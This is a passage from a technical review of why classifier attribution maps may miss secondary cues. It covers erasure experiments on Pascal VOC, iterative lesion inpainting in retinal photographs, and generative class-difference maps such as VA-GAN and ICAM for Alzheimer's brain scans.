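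Stammes and colleagues also added their adversary to an existing segmentation system. The final score on Pascal VOC 2012 rose from 60.7 to 62.8 per cent. Some animals gained much more, with cats rising from 71.7 to 82.1, dogs from 72.2 to 80.7 and horses from 68.2 to 76.4. These gains fit the idea that ordinary classifiers concentrate on heads and feet. But the score for sheep fell slightly, the scores for tables and sofas also fell, and the score for potted plants dropped from 37.8 to 15.4.

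These results describe the localiser, which is a different classifier from the one ordinary training would have produced. If its map covers the dog's body, the localiser has probably learned to respond to the body. The ordinary classifier may have ignored the body or scored it too low to pass the threshold.

### Removing lesions from retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, can produce several kinds of lesion in one eye, so it is a good medical test of the same idea. In *Iterative augmentation of visual evidence for weakly-supervised lesion localization*, González-Gonzalo, Liefers and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on 28,098 photographs of the retina to output a single number for the severity of the disease. Cases above a threshold are "referable", meaning at least moderate. On 53,576 new photographs, the classifier separated referable from other cases with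 a score of 0.93, where guessing would score 0.5.

The team then ran the following loop on each photograph that the classifier considered referable, without any further training:

1. Compute an attribution map.
2. Apply a threshold, chosen automatically from the spread of scores in that map, to select the marked areas.
3. Inpaint those areas, which means filling them in from the surrounding retina so that the lesion disappears.
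4. Run the same classifier on the altered photograph.
5. Repeat until the predicted severity falls below the threshold, or for at most 20 rounds.

Finally, they added up the maps from all the rounds, giving later ones less weight:

final map = Σₜ e^(−0.6t) × Mₜ

where Mₜ is the map from round t. The weights are 0.55 for the first round, 0.30 for the second and 0.17 for the third. A lesion that appears only in the third round therefore contributes about 30 per cent as much as one that scored equally high in the first.

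The team checked the maps on DiaretDB1, a set of 89 photographs in which four experts had outlined four types of lesion: haemorrhages (bleeds), microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), hard exudates (yellowish deposits) and soft exudates (pale, fluffy patches). The classifier labelled 75 of the photographs referable. The table shows sensitivity, the percentage of outlined lesions that a map detected at an average of ten false detections per image. Each entry gives the result for the first map, then for the combined map. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient map that passes only positive signals back through the network.

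| Lesion | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages | 65 → 74 | 41 → 58 | 43 → 37 |
| Microaneurysms | 42 → 50 | 29 → 25 | 11 → 11 |
| Hard exudates | 57 → 62 | 64 → 63 | 43 → 43 |
| Soft exudates | 67 → 93 | 83 → 98 | 58 → 60 |

The team got similar results with a second type of network. They also tested a classifier for another disease, age-related macular degeneration, trained on a separate collection of photographs. The disease's typical early lesions are drusen, which are deposits under the retina. With guided backpropagation, sensitivity to drusen rose from 38 to 44 per cent, and sensitivity to the lesions of advanced disease rose from 83 to 89 per cent. Averaged over diseases, networks and attribution methods, the relative improvement was 11.2 per cent.

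González-Gonzalo and colleagues found that severe cases took more rounds, and that the later maps highlighted lesions the first map had not. Because the classifier's weights never changed during the loop, this is good evidence that it already responded to many of the lesions missing from its first map. If it had learned to rely on haemorrhages and ignore exudates, removing the haemorrhages would have brought the predicted severity below the threshold, and the loop would have stopped with the exudates still unmarked.

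Inpainting may leave part of a lesion behind, so some rounds were probably spent removing the rest of lesions that the first map had already found. It may also leave a smear that the classifier treats as abnormal. Either problem would lead to extra rounds without by itself adding a new lesion to the count. Inpainting healthy patches of the same size would show how much of the fall in predicted severity is due to removing the lesions.

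Some attribution methods, including a close relative of guided backpropagation, also favour conspicuous spots such as the watermark in Clark and colleagues' experiment. Lesions stand out from the retina in much the same way. Integrated gradients favours bright pixels when the baseline is black, and its first maps marked the pale exudates more often than the dark haemorrhages and microaneurysms. The classifier may rely more on exudates, but the formula could produce the same pattern even if it doesn't.

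Mild disease counts as non-referable, so the loop can stop while lesions are still in the photograph. The classifier therefore doesn't necessarily ignore the lesions left unmarked at the end.

### The same classifier or a new one

Erasing a region provides different evidence depending on whether researchers retrain the classifier. Suppose they erase a dog's head and give the photograph back to the same classifier. If it still recognises the dog, it can already use something that remains, such as the body, even if the body contributed little to the original output.

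If the original classifier fails and a retrained one succeeds, the body is class-relevant, because the new classifier learned to recognise dogs by it. The original classifier may have ignored the body, but it may also have needed the body and the erased region together, or the grey hole may have caused the error. Retraining therefore mainly tests the data, and Konukoglu and colleagues used it for that purpose.

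Wei and colleagues say that erasing makes the classifier's performance break down, but the losses they report all come from retrained classifiers. Kweon, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Unlocking the Potential of Ordinary Classifier*, tested whether the retraining was necessary. They trained a classifier in the usual way, froze it, erased the region its map marked, and used it to compute a new map. The merged maps scored 51.3 per cent on the training photographs of Pascal VOC 2012, compared with 47.8 per cent for the first map alone. They concluded that the classifier had not ignored the less discriminative parts, which had scored low relative to the head and showed up on the map once the head was erased.

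This seriously challenges the usual explanation of incomplete maps, though the experiment is less decisive than the retinal one. A class activation map for "dog" can be computed even when the classifier no longer recognises a dog. Once the head is erased, rescaling the map can also make very weak evidence look strong. The 3.5-point gain shows that the classifier gave other parts of the object some positive weight, but not that this weight was enough to classify the photograph.

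Kweon and colleagues' full system comes closer to showing that. They trained a second network to produce masks and used the frozen classifier to evaluate them. In one photograph of a dog on a sofa, a mask covered only part of the sofa, and the frozen classifier still gave "sofa" a confidence of 0.43. Training then pushed the second network to enlarge the mask. If the mask spread onto the dog, the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell, which pushed the mask back.

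The resulting maps scored 56.0 per cent. When the mask-making network was used to evaluate its own masks instead, the score was 47.1, slightly worse than the plain maps. Supplementary results for *Unlocking the Potential of Ordinary Classifier* (2021) show smaller gains with two other types of frozen classifier, from 46.8 to 52.4 and from 48.9 to 52.3. The frozen classifiers evidently contained usable information about parts that their maps had scored too low.

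In *Anti-Adversarially Manipulated Attributions*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) adjust the photograph's pixels to raise a trained classifier's class score, rather than erasing the head, and then compute the map. This brings out less discriminative parts, but the map may highlight a part because the adjustment added evidence there that the original photograph did not contain. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli found a similar problem with gradient maps, which marked places where a digit could have been.

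The table sorts the methods by what happens to the classifier.

| Method | Classifier | What a newly marked part indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Retrained after each erasure | The part predicts the class. The first classifier may have ignored it. |
| Adversarial complementary learning | Second classifier trained on erased features | The same |
| Stammes and colleagues | Trained throughout against an adversary | The new classifier responds to the part. |
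| Kweon and colleagues, repeated maps | Frozen | The ordinary classifier gives the part some weight. |
| González-Gonzalo and colleagues | Frozen, with severity still above the threshold | The classifier can use what remains, probably including the part. |
| Lee and colleagues | Frozen, with an altered photograph | Strengthening the part would raise the class score. |

None of the retraining experiments shows that an ordinary photograph classifier ignored an animal's body, and the experiments with frozen classifiers suggest that such classifiers often did not ignore it. This is consistent with the ResNet-50 that Fel and colleagues examined, which had learned to detect ears and whiskers, although these features had less influence than simpler ones.

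### Thresholds, resolution and object size

If the classifier does respond to the body, the threshold is one possible reason the map leaves it out. Choe and colleagues compared plain class activation maps with five later methods, several of which hide or erase parts of the image during training. Earlier publications had reported large improvements, such as from 49.4 to 62.3 per cent on a collection of bird photographs. Choe and colleagues gave every method the same number of hand-drawn outlines for tuning and scored each method at its own best threshold.

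Most of the later methods' improvement over the plain maps disappeared. Averaged over three collections of photographs and three types of network, the plain maps scored 63.8 per cent and the later methods between 62.7 and 64.0. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that the plain maps came first on a revised version of the score. In one photograph of a duck, the plain map peaked sharply at the face, while two of the later methods spread their scores over the body. The best threshold was 0.15 for the plain map and 0.25 and 0.35 for the other two. A fixed threshold of 0.2, which was common, would have cut off part of the duck that the plain map had marked.

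Stammes and colleagues' adversary may have benefited in the same way, since they compared different values of α at a fixed threshold of 0.3. They argue that lowering the threshold can't replace the adversary, because the ordinary localiser has not learned to find the rest of the object. Comparing each version at its own best threshold would test this argument.

Even with a better threshold, the plain maps are not good. In the same comparison, a blob drawn in the centre of every image, regardless of its content, scored 52.3 per cent, and a network trained directly on the few hand-drawn outlines scored 75.7 per cent. Choosing the best threshold also requires outlines, which a scientist hoping to discover unknown effects of a disease does not have. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that accuracy dropped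 significantly when they chose models and thresholds without outlines.

Some steps in calculating the map can also shrink the marked area. *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Bae et al., 2020) improved the maps by changing how the network averages its feature maps, limiting negative weights, and setting the threshold by percentile instead of as a fraction of the maximum. With a percentile, one extremely high value at a dog's nose no longer raises the threshold for the rest of the dog.

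*Bridging the Gap Between Classification and Localization* (2022) splits each value in the map into two factors: the strength of the network's activity at that position and that activity's similarity to the pattern of weights for the class. If the head has a strength of 10, the body has a strength of 1.5, and both have a similarity of 0.8, their scores are 8 and 1.2. The body matches the class as well as the head does, but its score is 15 per cent of the maximum, which is below the usual threshold.

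Class activation maps are also coarse. In *Region-CAM*, Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) kept the classifier and changed only how they computed the map. They summed the positive gradients from several layers, used the network's early layers to divide the photograph into regions of similar appearance, and averaged the scores within each region. This raised the overlap score on the Pascal VOC 2012 training photographs from 46.5 to 60.1 per cent, a bigger gain than Kweon and colleagues got from repeated erasing.

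The gain does not show that the classifier used the whole object. Averaging scores within a region spreads them to every pixel in it, so a tail that the classifier did not use can get a score because it looks like the face. The same could happen with the colour-based method of Simonyan and colleagues.

Gradient maps are a more informative comparison, because they measure how the output responds to individual pixels. Maruf, Daw and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Discriminative Regions*, divided each object into a part where the class activation map scored at least 0.25 and a part where it scored less. For each type of map, they then chose the threshold that gave the best overlap score. At those thresholds, the class activation maps covered 44 per cent of the low-scoring part and the gradient maps 56 per cent. In one photograph of a bird, the gradient map recovered most of the body, and 16 per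 cent of the bird was missing from both maps.

The team traced this to the way convolutional layers overlap. A pixel on the bird's body can have no activity above it in the last layer and still affect activity at the head, because each layer combines neighbouring positions. They trained small networks on handwritten digits with filters of different widths. When every filter covered a single position, the two kinds of map performed about equally well, and the gradient maps' advantage grew with filter width. A blank area in a class activation map can therefore contain pixels that influence the output.

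The gradient maps were noisier, however. Only 46 per cent of the pixels they marked belonged to the object, compared with 56 per cent for the class activation maps, and their overall overlap score was 37.7 per cent, compared with 43.7. Some of the extra coverage may be noise that falls on bodies and backgrounds alike. Maruf and colleagues also describe the low-scoring parts as ones whose removal has little effect on accuracy, but they identified these parts by applying a threshold to the map, not by removing them.

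Hou and colleagues observe that class activation maps work well for small objects but miss most of large ones. The coarse grid may partly create this difference, since the classifier could be relying on the same feature, such as a dog's head, in both cases. On a grid of 14 by 14 cells over an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels wide. A dog 40 pixels long spans two or three cells, so a mark on its head spills over much of its body when the map is enlarged. A dog 200 pixels long spans twelve or thirteen cells, so the same mark leaves most of its body blank.

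### Transformers and image-text models

These experiments used convolutional networks, but newer segmentation systems often start from other kinds of model. Transformers divide an image into patches and let each patch exchange information with all the others. CLIP, which *SSR* (2025) and *DiCLIP* (2026) use for segmentation, learned to match images with their captions. Captions can mention details that a class label leaves out, which might lead a model to learn more cues. But a model can often pick out the right caption from a dog's head alone, so it may not learn the other cues.

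Better outlines from such systems may come from components other than the classifier, so they would not show which parts of the image the classifier used. Cai and Abhayaratne object to refining maps with the Segment Anything Model for this reason, because its developers trained it on more than a billion outlines. A system that includes it can trace a whole dog even if the classifier responded only to the head.

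The test with a frozen model still works. Researchers could erase the head from photographs of dogs and check whether CLIP still matches the edited photographs to "a photo of a dog" more closely than to captions about other animals. They should erase the pixels, not the model's internal activity at that position, because a transformer may already have copied information about the head into the patches that cover the body. Maruf and colleagues point out that class activation maps are difficult to adapt to transformers, but researchers can compute gradient maps for any network with differentiable layers, so they can also run the repeated-map experiment.

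## Brain scans: mapping the difference between classes with a generator

Erasing part of an image and repeating the attribution still relies on a classifier to identify each new region. Baumgartner and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need a classifier, called VA-GAN (for "visual attribution" and "generative adversarial network"). It learns to edit a patient's brain scan until the scan could pass for one from a comparison group, the baseline class. The edit is a *class-difference map*, an image of the changes that would turn a member of one class into a plausible member of another.

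### How VA-GAN learns the edit

VA-GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The *generator* takes a patient's scan x and returns a map M(x) of the same size, with positive values where the scan should become brighter and negative values where it should become darker. Adding the map to the scan gives the edited scan, x + M(x). The *critic* takes either an edited scan or a real one from the baseline class and returns a single score D. Training repeats three steps:

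1. The generator edits a few patients' scans.
2. The critic's weights change so that real baseline scans score higher and edited scans score lower. This usually happens five times in a row.
3. The generator's weights change so that its edited scans score higher.

The critic tries to maximise the following quantity, and the generator tries to minimise it:

average D(baseline scan) − average D(x + M(x)) + λ × ‖M(x)‖₁

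The last term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in the map, weighted by λ. Without this penalty, the generator could replace the patient's brain with another, healthy-looking brain. The map would then mix the effects of the disease with ordinary differences between two people.

The critic's slope is also limited, so that its score never changes by more than the image does. Under this limit, the largest difference in average score that any critic can produce between the two groups equals the *Wasserstein distance* between them, which is the smallest average change that would turn one group of images into the other. This distance is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution.

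### What a perfect match would remove

Suppose every patient has a bright lesion of size 4 and a faint lesion of size 1, and nobody in the baseline class has either. Gradient starvation would lead a classifier to rely mostly on the bright lesion. The critic does the same at first, but the generator learns to remove that lesion. This reduces the distance between the groups from √(4² + 1²), or about 4.12, to 1, and the critic can then separate them only by the faint lesion. Training on the critic's scores then leads the generator to remove the faint lesion too.

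If the match were perfect, no measurement could distinguish the edited patient scans from scans of the baseline class. The edits would therefore have removed every difference between the classes, including the redundant ones that a classifier can ignore.

A perfect match would also keep suppressors out of the map. In the example of the disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, the generator can match the two groups by lowering the patients' marker levels without changing their sex. Both groups already have the same proportion of men and women, so changing some patients' sex would make the groups differ. The smallest successful edit therefore changes only the marker, whereas an attribution map for a good classifier would also mark sex.

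Real training doesn't produce a perfect match because the critic is a finite network that learns from a few thousand scans. It can miss a subtle difference, and training doesn't push the generator to remove a difference that the critic misses. The penalty can also leave a difference in place, because every unit of change adds λ units of penalty and reduces the distance by at most one unit. If the critic has only partly learned the faint lesion, removing it may increase the penalty more than it reduces the distance.

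Even a perfect match between groups doesn't guarantee a complete map for every patient. If 80 per cent of patients and 20 per cent of the baseline class have a lesion, the generator has to leave it in 20 per cent of the edited scans to match the groups. A quarter of the patients with the lesion will then get a map that doesn't mark it, even though it is four times as common among patients as in the baseline class.

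### The two squares

Baumgartner and colleagues first tested VA-GAN on 10,000 artificial images of blurred noise. Half were "healthy" and contained only noise. Each "patient" image also had a square in the centre and a second square in either the lower right or the upper left, shifted at random by up to five pixels. Both subtypes had the same label, so the central square was enough to identify every patient.

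The team compared each map with the true squares by *normalised cross-correlation* (NCC), which multiplies two images pixel by pixel, sums the products and rescales the total so that a perfect match scores 1, regardless of the map's overall brightness. VA-GAN scored 0.94, and its maps consistently showed both squares in full. Class activation maps scored 0.48, integrated gradients 0.36 and guided backpropagation 0.14. The two gradient-based methods tended to mark only the central square, and mostly its edges.

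The team also tried editing an image to lower a classifier's score, with no critic to keep the result realistic. That method scored 0.06 and marked only edges. VA-GAN also edits the image, so its success seems to come from the critic.

The low scores of the gradient-based maps are weaker evidence of an ignored cue than they appear. If the two squares are equally large and bright, a map that fills in the central square perfectly but omits the other square scores about 0.7. Scores of 0.36 and 0.14 must therefore have another cause as well, and the maps' focus on edges is an obvious candidate. If the squares were 20 pixels wide, for example, a one-pixel outline of the central square would score about 0.31, and outlines of both squares would score only 0.44.

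Class activation maps found both squares most of the time. The team noted that many positions in the last feature map could not receive input from both squares, which may have helped to separate them, but did not investigate further. This result counts against the claim that classifiers ignore redundant cues. The class score in such a network rises with the map's total, so a positive value at the off-centre square means that the square added to the score. Because the filters are the same everywhere, a network that has learned to detect a square in the centre will tend to detect a similar one in the corner.

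The classifier behind the gradient-based maps had a different design, with two fully connected layers at the end, and could more easily have treated the two positions differently. Reviewers suggested that this design caused the poor maps. Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues repeated the test in the paper's supplementary material, using a network that averages its last feature maps over all positions. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps now marked some pixels of the off-centre square, "albeit very faintly". The networks still concentrated on one edge of a square, and which edge depended on the random starting weights.

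Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a direct test of whether the classifier relied on the off-centre squares. Erasing the central square from the patient images and running the same classifier again would have shown whether it could use the off-centre ones. Pasting off-centre squares into healthy images would have shown whether they had any effect on its output. The experiment therefore shows that gradient-based maps can miss a class-relevant cue, but not whether the classifier had ignored it.

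### From mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease

For a test on real scans, Baumgartner and colleagues used data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study that scans volunteers at regular intervals. They used 5,778 scans of 1,288 people with either Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a slight decline in thinking and memory that often precedes Alzheimer's. MCI was the baseline class. No person had scans in both the training and test sets.

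They chose MCI because some of these volunteers developed Alzheimer's disease during the study. For 50 such converters in the test set, the team aligned a scan from before the diagnosis changed with one from after, then subtracted one from the other to get an observed map of how that person's brain had changed. VA-GAN had to predict this map from the later scan alone.

VA-GAN's predictions marked shrinkage in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and around the ventricles, fluid-filled spaces that widen as the surrounding tissue shrinks. In a patient at a later stage, they also marked the temporal lobe. The gradient-based maps were very noisy and tended to mark only the hippocampus. Class activation maps were too coarse to interpret with confidence but seemed to highlight similar areas. VA-GAN's average NCC with the observed maps was 0.27, and the other methods scored between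 0.05 and 0.13.

Baumgartner and colleagues thought the classifiers had probably learned to use only the most discriminative features, since the hippocampus is the most predictive region for Alzheimer's disease but far from the only one affected. They didn't test this by altering the hippocampus or any other region and checking the classifier's output. Konukoglu and colleagues had already shown that much of the cortex carries information about the disease, so the regions missing from the maps were probably relevant to the diagnosis. It is still unclear whether the classifiers ignored those regions or used them without the maps marking them.

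The team was also cautious about the scores, writing that it was "hard to draw conclusions from these figures". The observed maps contain errors from imperfect alignment and from differences in brightness between scans. They also contain changes unrelated to the disease, most clearly ageing, because the two scans come from different visits. A low NCC may therefore result from flaws in the observed map as much as from flaws in the generated one.

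The choice of baseline also limits what the maps can show. People with MCI may already have lost some hippocampal tissue, and a map from Alzheimer's disease to MCI leaves out that earlier loss. Seeing everything the disease has done to a brain would require healthy people as the baseline. Baumgartner and colleagues considered this feasible, but too few ADNI volunteers had gone from healthy to Alzheimer's disease for them to check the results.

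### Separate codes for class and content

VA-GAN needs a patient's class in advance and produces only one map per scan. Bass and colleagues designed ICAM to remove both restrictions. ICAM turns each scan into two sets of numbers, called codes, and a generator can rebuild the image from them. The *content code* should hold everything unrelated to the class, such as the location of brain structures and the pattern of folds. The *attribute code* should hold everything related to the class, and a classification layer predicts the class from it.

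To encourage this separation, training rewards the encoder when another network fails to predict the class from the content code. The generator must also rebuild the original scan from its two codes, which discourages the encoders from discarding information.

To make a map, ICAM keeps the patient's content code and draws random attribute codes until the classification layer places one in the other class. It then generates a new scan from the two codes and subtracts the original. Repeating the draw gives many maps for one patient. Their average shows the typical change, and their variance shows where plausible changes differ.

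ICAM can still leave out a secondary cue if the separation fails. In early versions, the attribute code was a list of numbers, and Bass and colleagues observed that some class information ended up in the content code instead. The generator carries the content code over unchanged, so a cue encoded there tends to stay in the new scan and be missing from the map. Arranging the attribute code as a three-dimensional grid improved the separation.

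They also simulated lesions in slices of real brain scans. Two of eight chosen regions had a lesion in every "patient", and the other six had lesions at random. This setup is nearly ideal for testing whether attribution maps leave out features a classifier ignores, because a classifier could do well using only the two constant lesions, although some slices didn't contain them. ICAM scored an NCC of 0.435 for removing lesions and 0.332 for adding them. These scores were better than those of the image-translation network it builds on, but far below VA-GAN's 0.94 on plain squares. They didn't compare ICAM with attribution maps from an ordinary classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a classifier would have ignored the random lesions.

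### Why the scores changed between the two papers

Bass and colleagues repeated the Alzheimer's comparison with 931 training scans and 61 converters for testing. The table shows the average NCC for maps from Alzheimer's disease to MCI beside the earlier results. It also shows the attribution methods' scores on ICAM's attribute encoder.

| Method | Baumgartner and colleagues | Bass and colleagues, ordinary classifier or generator | Bass and colleagues, ICAM's encoder |
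|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.05 | 0.541 | 0.295 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.378 | 0.269 |
| Occlusion | not tested | 0.360 | 0.235 |
| Class activation maps | 0.09 | 0.321 (Grad-CAM) | not tested |
| VA-GAN | 0.27 | 0.653 | does not apply |
| ICAM | not tested | 0.683 | does not apply |

Guided backpropagation improved more than tenfold, and VA-GAN's lead over it shrank from a factor of 5.4 to 1.2. Bass and colleagues suggest that stricter data selection might explain why their VA-GAN maps differed from the originals. They used only scans from 3-tesla magnets, while about half of the earlier scans came from weaker 1.5-tesla ones. They also prepared the scans slightly differently.

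How the two teams calculated the score probably matters too. Bass and colleagues used the absolute values of the maps, which can raise an NCC by itself. For two images of unrelated Gaussian noise, the expected score is 2/π, or about 0.64, if the calculation uses the absolute values of both and doesn't first subtract their averages. The earlier team used absolute values only for the gradient-based maps. If the observed maps kept their signs, the gradient-based methods could not have matched both the areas that brightened and the areas that darkened, which would have lowered their scores.

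Scoring a map of random noise would show how much of the score comes from the calculation itself. It would also help to score the average change across all converters as a prediction for each patient. If that average scored about as well as ICAM, a high NCC would not be evidence that the maps capture what is particular to one patient.

Model selection favoured the generators over the attribution methods. During training, Bass and colleagues kept the version of each generator whose maps had the highest NCC on a separate set of converters. They couldn't do this for the attribution methods, which produce maps only after training, so they kept the most accurate version of the classifier, which isn't necessarily the one whose maps look most like atrophy. Between the two generators, VA-GAN was at a disadvantage because its training often broke down after about 150 passes through the data, while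 ICAM had extra rounds of refinement.

The gap of 0.03 between ICAM and VA-GAN is small. Their scores varied across the 61 patients with standard deviations of 0.097 and 0.142, so the gap could easily be due to chance if the two sets of scores were independent. Comparing the scores patient by patient would be a more sensitive test.

Guided backpropagation's score of 0.541 is hard to take as evidence that the method explains the classifier. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024), a review of 75 studies, cites an analysis which found that the method's maps do not depend on the weights in a network's higher layers or on the labels of the training examples. Such a method may score well because brain shrinkage tends to appear along the boundaries between tissue and fluid, which are also strong edges in the image.

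### Whether ICAM explains its own classifier

Unlike VA-GAN, ICAM contains a classifier, and its maps come from the same attribute code that its classification layer uses. But a map that shows all the effects of the disease may still not explain ICAM's prediction. If ICAM's encoder relied on all the features that its generator changes, one might expect attribution maps computed from the encoder to resemble the real disease effects more closely than maps from an ordinary classifier do, but they scored lower (right-hand column of the table).

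One possible reason is that the attribution methods performed badly on this encoder. Another is that the classification layer uses only part of the attribute code. The generator needs the other part to produce a realistic scan, but the classification layer can ignore that part. ICAM's map would then include changes that don't affect its own prediction. Changing one region at a time and recording the predicted class would distinguish between these explanations.

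A later version of the method provides a little evidence that the maps do follow the model's predictions. In *ICAM-reg*, Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2021) trained it to predict people's ages from brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Among older people, the average value of the map correlated slightly more strongly with the age the model predicted (0.306) than with the person's true age (0.255), though both correlations are weak.

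Another result in the same paper is more encouraging for discovering secondary cues. The team trained the model to predict how early a baby had been born. Its maps also marked small white matter lesions, which are common in babies born early, although nobody had labelled the lesions for training. The team only examined individual examples by eye, so the result doesn't show how many lesions the method misses.

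### Checking whether the class has changed

If an edited scan matches the baseline class, a new classifier should assign it to that class. Bass and colleagues tested this with the UK Biobank scans, using people aged 45 to 60 as one class and people aged 70 to 80 as the other. They edited scans of older people to look young, then gave them to a separately trained classifier.

The classifier labelled 93.8 per cent of real young brains as young, compared with 82.2 per cent of the brains edited by ICAM and only 12.2 per cent of those edited by VA-GAN. VA-GAN had therefore left much of the evidence of age in place, although its training is supposed to continue until no class difference remains. Bass and colleagues observed that it changed the brightness of pixels but not the shape of structures, whereas ICAM could shrink the ventricles or enlarge the folds.

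This is the most direct evidence that a generator's map can be incomplete. However, a competing team trained VA-GAN for this comparison, and on ageing instead of Alzheimer's disease, so VA-GAN may do better under other conditions. The classifier also had the same design as ICAM's attribute encoder, which may have helped ICAM.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an edit is complete either, because the new classifier may rely on one strong cue, such as ventricle size, and accept any brain in which the generator has corrected that cue. A stricter test would train a fresh classifier to tell edited scans from real baseline scans. If it did no better than chance on new examples, few easily learnable differences could remain.

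In *Visual Attribution using Adversarial Latent Transformations*, Zia, Wahab and colleagues raise the related worry that a generator working directly on pixels may learn imperceptible changes that fool its critic without altering anything a doctor would recognise. Their method, VA2LT, edits a compressed code of 256 numbers and decodes the result into an image, which makes such changes harder to produce. On scans of brain tumours with known outlines, VA2LT's maps had an overlap score of 92.0 per cent, compared with 89.5 for VA-GAN, 54.7 for Grad-CAM and 30.8 for class activation maps.

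These scores have a firmer basis than the Alzheimer's comparisons because the outlines show where each tumour is. But a tumour is usually a single conspicuous region, so the test provides little evidence about secondary cues. The team's artificial images don't test redundancy because each had only one circle, whereas Baumgartner and colleagues used two squares. On ADNI, VA2LT scored a higher NCC than VA-GAN (0.39 against 0.27), but its standard deviation was 0.38. At one point the paper also describes the NCC as comparing the generated image with the input image, which would measure how little the scan had changed rather than how well the map matched the disease.

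### Other differences between the groups

A generator that matches two groups will remove any difference it can detect, whether or not the disease caused it. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed how strongly the make-up of the groups can affect the result. They trained networks to convert one type of MRI image into another, a task that should leave any tumour in place. Half the source images contained tumours, and the team varied the share of tumours among the target images from 0 to 100 per cent.

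One of the networks was a CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired images. It removed tumours from patients' scans when none of its target images contained a tumour, and added tumours to healthy scans when all of them did. A separate classifier, which was 80 per cent accurate, detected more tumours in the converted images as the share of target images with tumours rose. A network that learned by comparing matched pairs of images pixel by pixel showed the least bias. Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors not use converted images like these for diagnosis.

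VA-GAN is meant to remove the signs of disease, but it also removes anything else that differs between the classes. In the ICAM-reg data, for example, the Alzheimer's patients were on average 2.7 years older than the people with MCI. Part of the class difference is therefore ordinary ageing, which a map can show as an effect of the disease. The converters had also aged between their two scans, so wrongly including ageing may even raise a map's NCC.

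Scanners can cause the same problem. If a hospital scans most of its Alzheimer's patients on one machine and most of its MCI patients on another, the generator will learn to convert one machine's images into the other's. Researchers can reduce these problems by matching the groups for age, sex and scanner, but they can only match for factors they know about and have recorded.

The map also describes a whole population as much as the individual. Bass and colleagues found that both ICAM and VA-GAN sometimes marked shrinkage in the hippocampus when the patient's pair of scans showed none. They suggest that measurement noise or differences in the timing of the disease may be responsible. For instance, the patient may have lost that tissue before the first scan. A generator could also mark shrinkage there simply because most patients have it.

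These maps show how the classes differ, not which features a particular classifier uses. Suppose a watermark appears on 80 per cent of patients' scans and 20 per cent of the others. A good class-difference map will mark the watermark on most of the scans that have it, whether a hospital's classifier relies on it or ignores it. An auditor could therefore use the map to spot a problem in the data, but not to test the classifier.

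Many classification tasks also have no natural baseline. An Alzheimer's patient can have a healthy counterpart, but a photograph of a dog has no obvious one. If the other class is "cat", the map will mark the dog's tail only where it differs from a cat's, but if it is "empty lawn", the map will mark the whole dog.

Even in medicine, the baseline depends on the purpose. *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) treats the scans in ADNI as "approximately healthy" because they contain no large lesions such as tumours or strokes. That is reasonable for a model meant to restore brains damaged by strokes, but its maps could leave out the shrinkage that Baumgartner and colleagues were looking for, because the scans treated as healthy include brains with that shrinkage.

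### Newer generators

*Cycle consistency* is one way to keep irrelevant changes out of the map. A second generator converts the edited scan back, and training penalises any difference from the original. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) argues that earlier generative methods leave too much freedom in how a patient's scan becomes a healthy one, so their maps can include differences unrelated to the disease. Murtaza adds a cycle-consistent loss to address this. Cohen and colleagues point out that the constraint is weaker than it seems, because a network can hide the information it needs to reconstruct the original inside the edited image. Their CycleGAN added and removed tumours despite this constraint.

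Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have begun to replace adversarial training. *VALD-MD* (2024) uses one to turn a diseased image into a healthy counterpart and map the difference. *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025) takes age and sex as inputs and adjusts the volumes of particular brain regions before regenerating the scan. In principle, changing the disease while keeping age fixed would separate the effects of the two, but only if the model has learned the effect of age correctly, which is difficult if few people in the data are both old and healthy.

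Researchers have also developed better ways to check the edits. In *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) adapted six generative models to edit ADNI scans by changing the volumes of brain regions. They checked whether the results were realistic, whether each edit had its intended effect and changed no more than it should, and whether reversing it restored the original. They concluded that models need to better capture how the parts of the brain depend on one another. A model that shrinks the hippocampus without also adjusting the connected regions will produce a map that leaves out secondary cues, as a classifier's map does.

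### Attribution maps for dementia in 2026

Attribution methods are still widely used on brain scans, and newer results look less confined to the hippocampus. In *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging-Based Dementia Diagnosis*, Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied eleven methods to networks that distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. They used a convolutional network and a transformer, both pretrained on photographs, and trained separate versions on horizontal, front-facing and side-on slices through the middle of the brain. The maps, averaged over everyone the networks classified as having the disease, marked the hippocampus as well as the ventricles, the corpus callosum (which connects the brain's two halves) and the cingulate gyrus.

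This could mean that pretrained networks use more cues than the classifiers of 2017 did, but other differences might explain it. Distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from good health is easier than distinguishing it from MCI. An average over many people can also include regions that appear in only a few individual maps. And a side-on slice through the middle of the brain passes between the two hippocampi, so a network trained on such slices has to use other cues.

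The side-on networks still reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the two classes' accuracies) of 66 to 69 per cent on new scans from the same source, compared with 75 to 79 per cent for the front-facing ones. Regions outside the hippocampus therefore contain information that predicts the label. Some of it may concern age, because the patients in the training set were about five years older than the healthy people. The patients also included fewer women. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the marked ventricles and white matter may partly reflect these differences.

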